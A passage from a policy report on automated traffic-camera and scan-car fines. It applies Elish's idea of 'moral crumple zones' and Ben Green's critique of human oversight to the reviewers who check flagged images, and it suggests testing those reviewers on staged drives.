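*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the person nearest the machine can take the blame when a complex system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Blaming them protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

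One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A control-room light led operators to think a valve had closed, when it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the early blame fell on the operators. The reviewers in New York and the police in England also relied on evidence that was misleading in a way they could not see. If their employers had blamed them for the wrong tickets, they would have fitted Elish's description well.

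None of the published accounts of the wrong fines described in this report mentions a reviewer losing a job or being disciplined. The drivers suffered most, through lost time, lost money and worry. Agencies may not have needed someone to blame, because traffic reviewers are usually anonymous and a single fine attracts far less attention than a nuclear accident. Reviewers could still be blamed in a large scandal, especially if they work for a contractor.

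Ben Green's criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) fits these systems more closely. He examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software, and he argues that the evidence doesn't support this reliance because people often miss the software's bad advice or override its good advice. The policies can do harm by making faulty systems seem acceptable. An official can answer criticism by pointing to the person who approves each decision, and nobody has to show that the software was suitable.

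The Dutch minister gave this kind of answer when asked about scan-car errors. The experiments with labelled faces also support part of Green's argument.

Yet traffic cameras also provide a good reason to keep the reviewer. Queensland's company reviewers reject more than two million flags a year, and a stricter threshold could replace them only by letting more offenders go. Much of the research Green draws on concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge can't check by looking at the defendant. A reviewer can often see from the picture that a supposed phone is a coffee cup. Human review should therefore work better for phones than for risk scores, and Green's criticism applies most strongly when the picture doesn't show the deciding fact.

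A reviewer can also apply a rule such as "when in doubt, throw it out" to a situation that the designers did not foresee. A driver can argue with a named office that has to defend its decisions. These advantages depend on the reviewer having enough time and the authority to say no.

Green wants the agency to show, before it adopts a system, that using the software is justified and that the planned human oversight works in practice, rather than simply taking people out of the process. The public should then be able to examine that evidence and have a say in whether the agency goes ahead. For a camera that detects phone use, the agency could have its real reviewers check pictures from staged drives at their normal working speed. If they confirmed one wallet in five as a phone, the agency would have to improve the process before issuing any fines.
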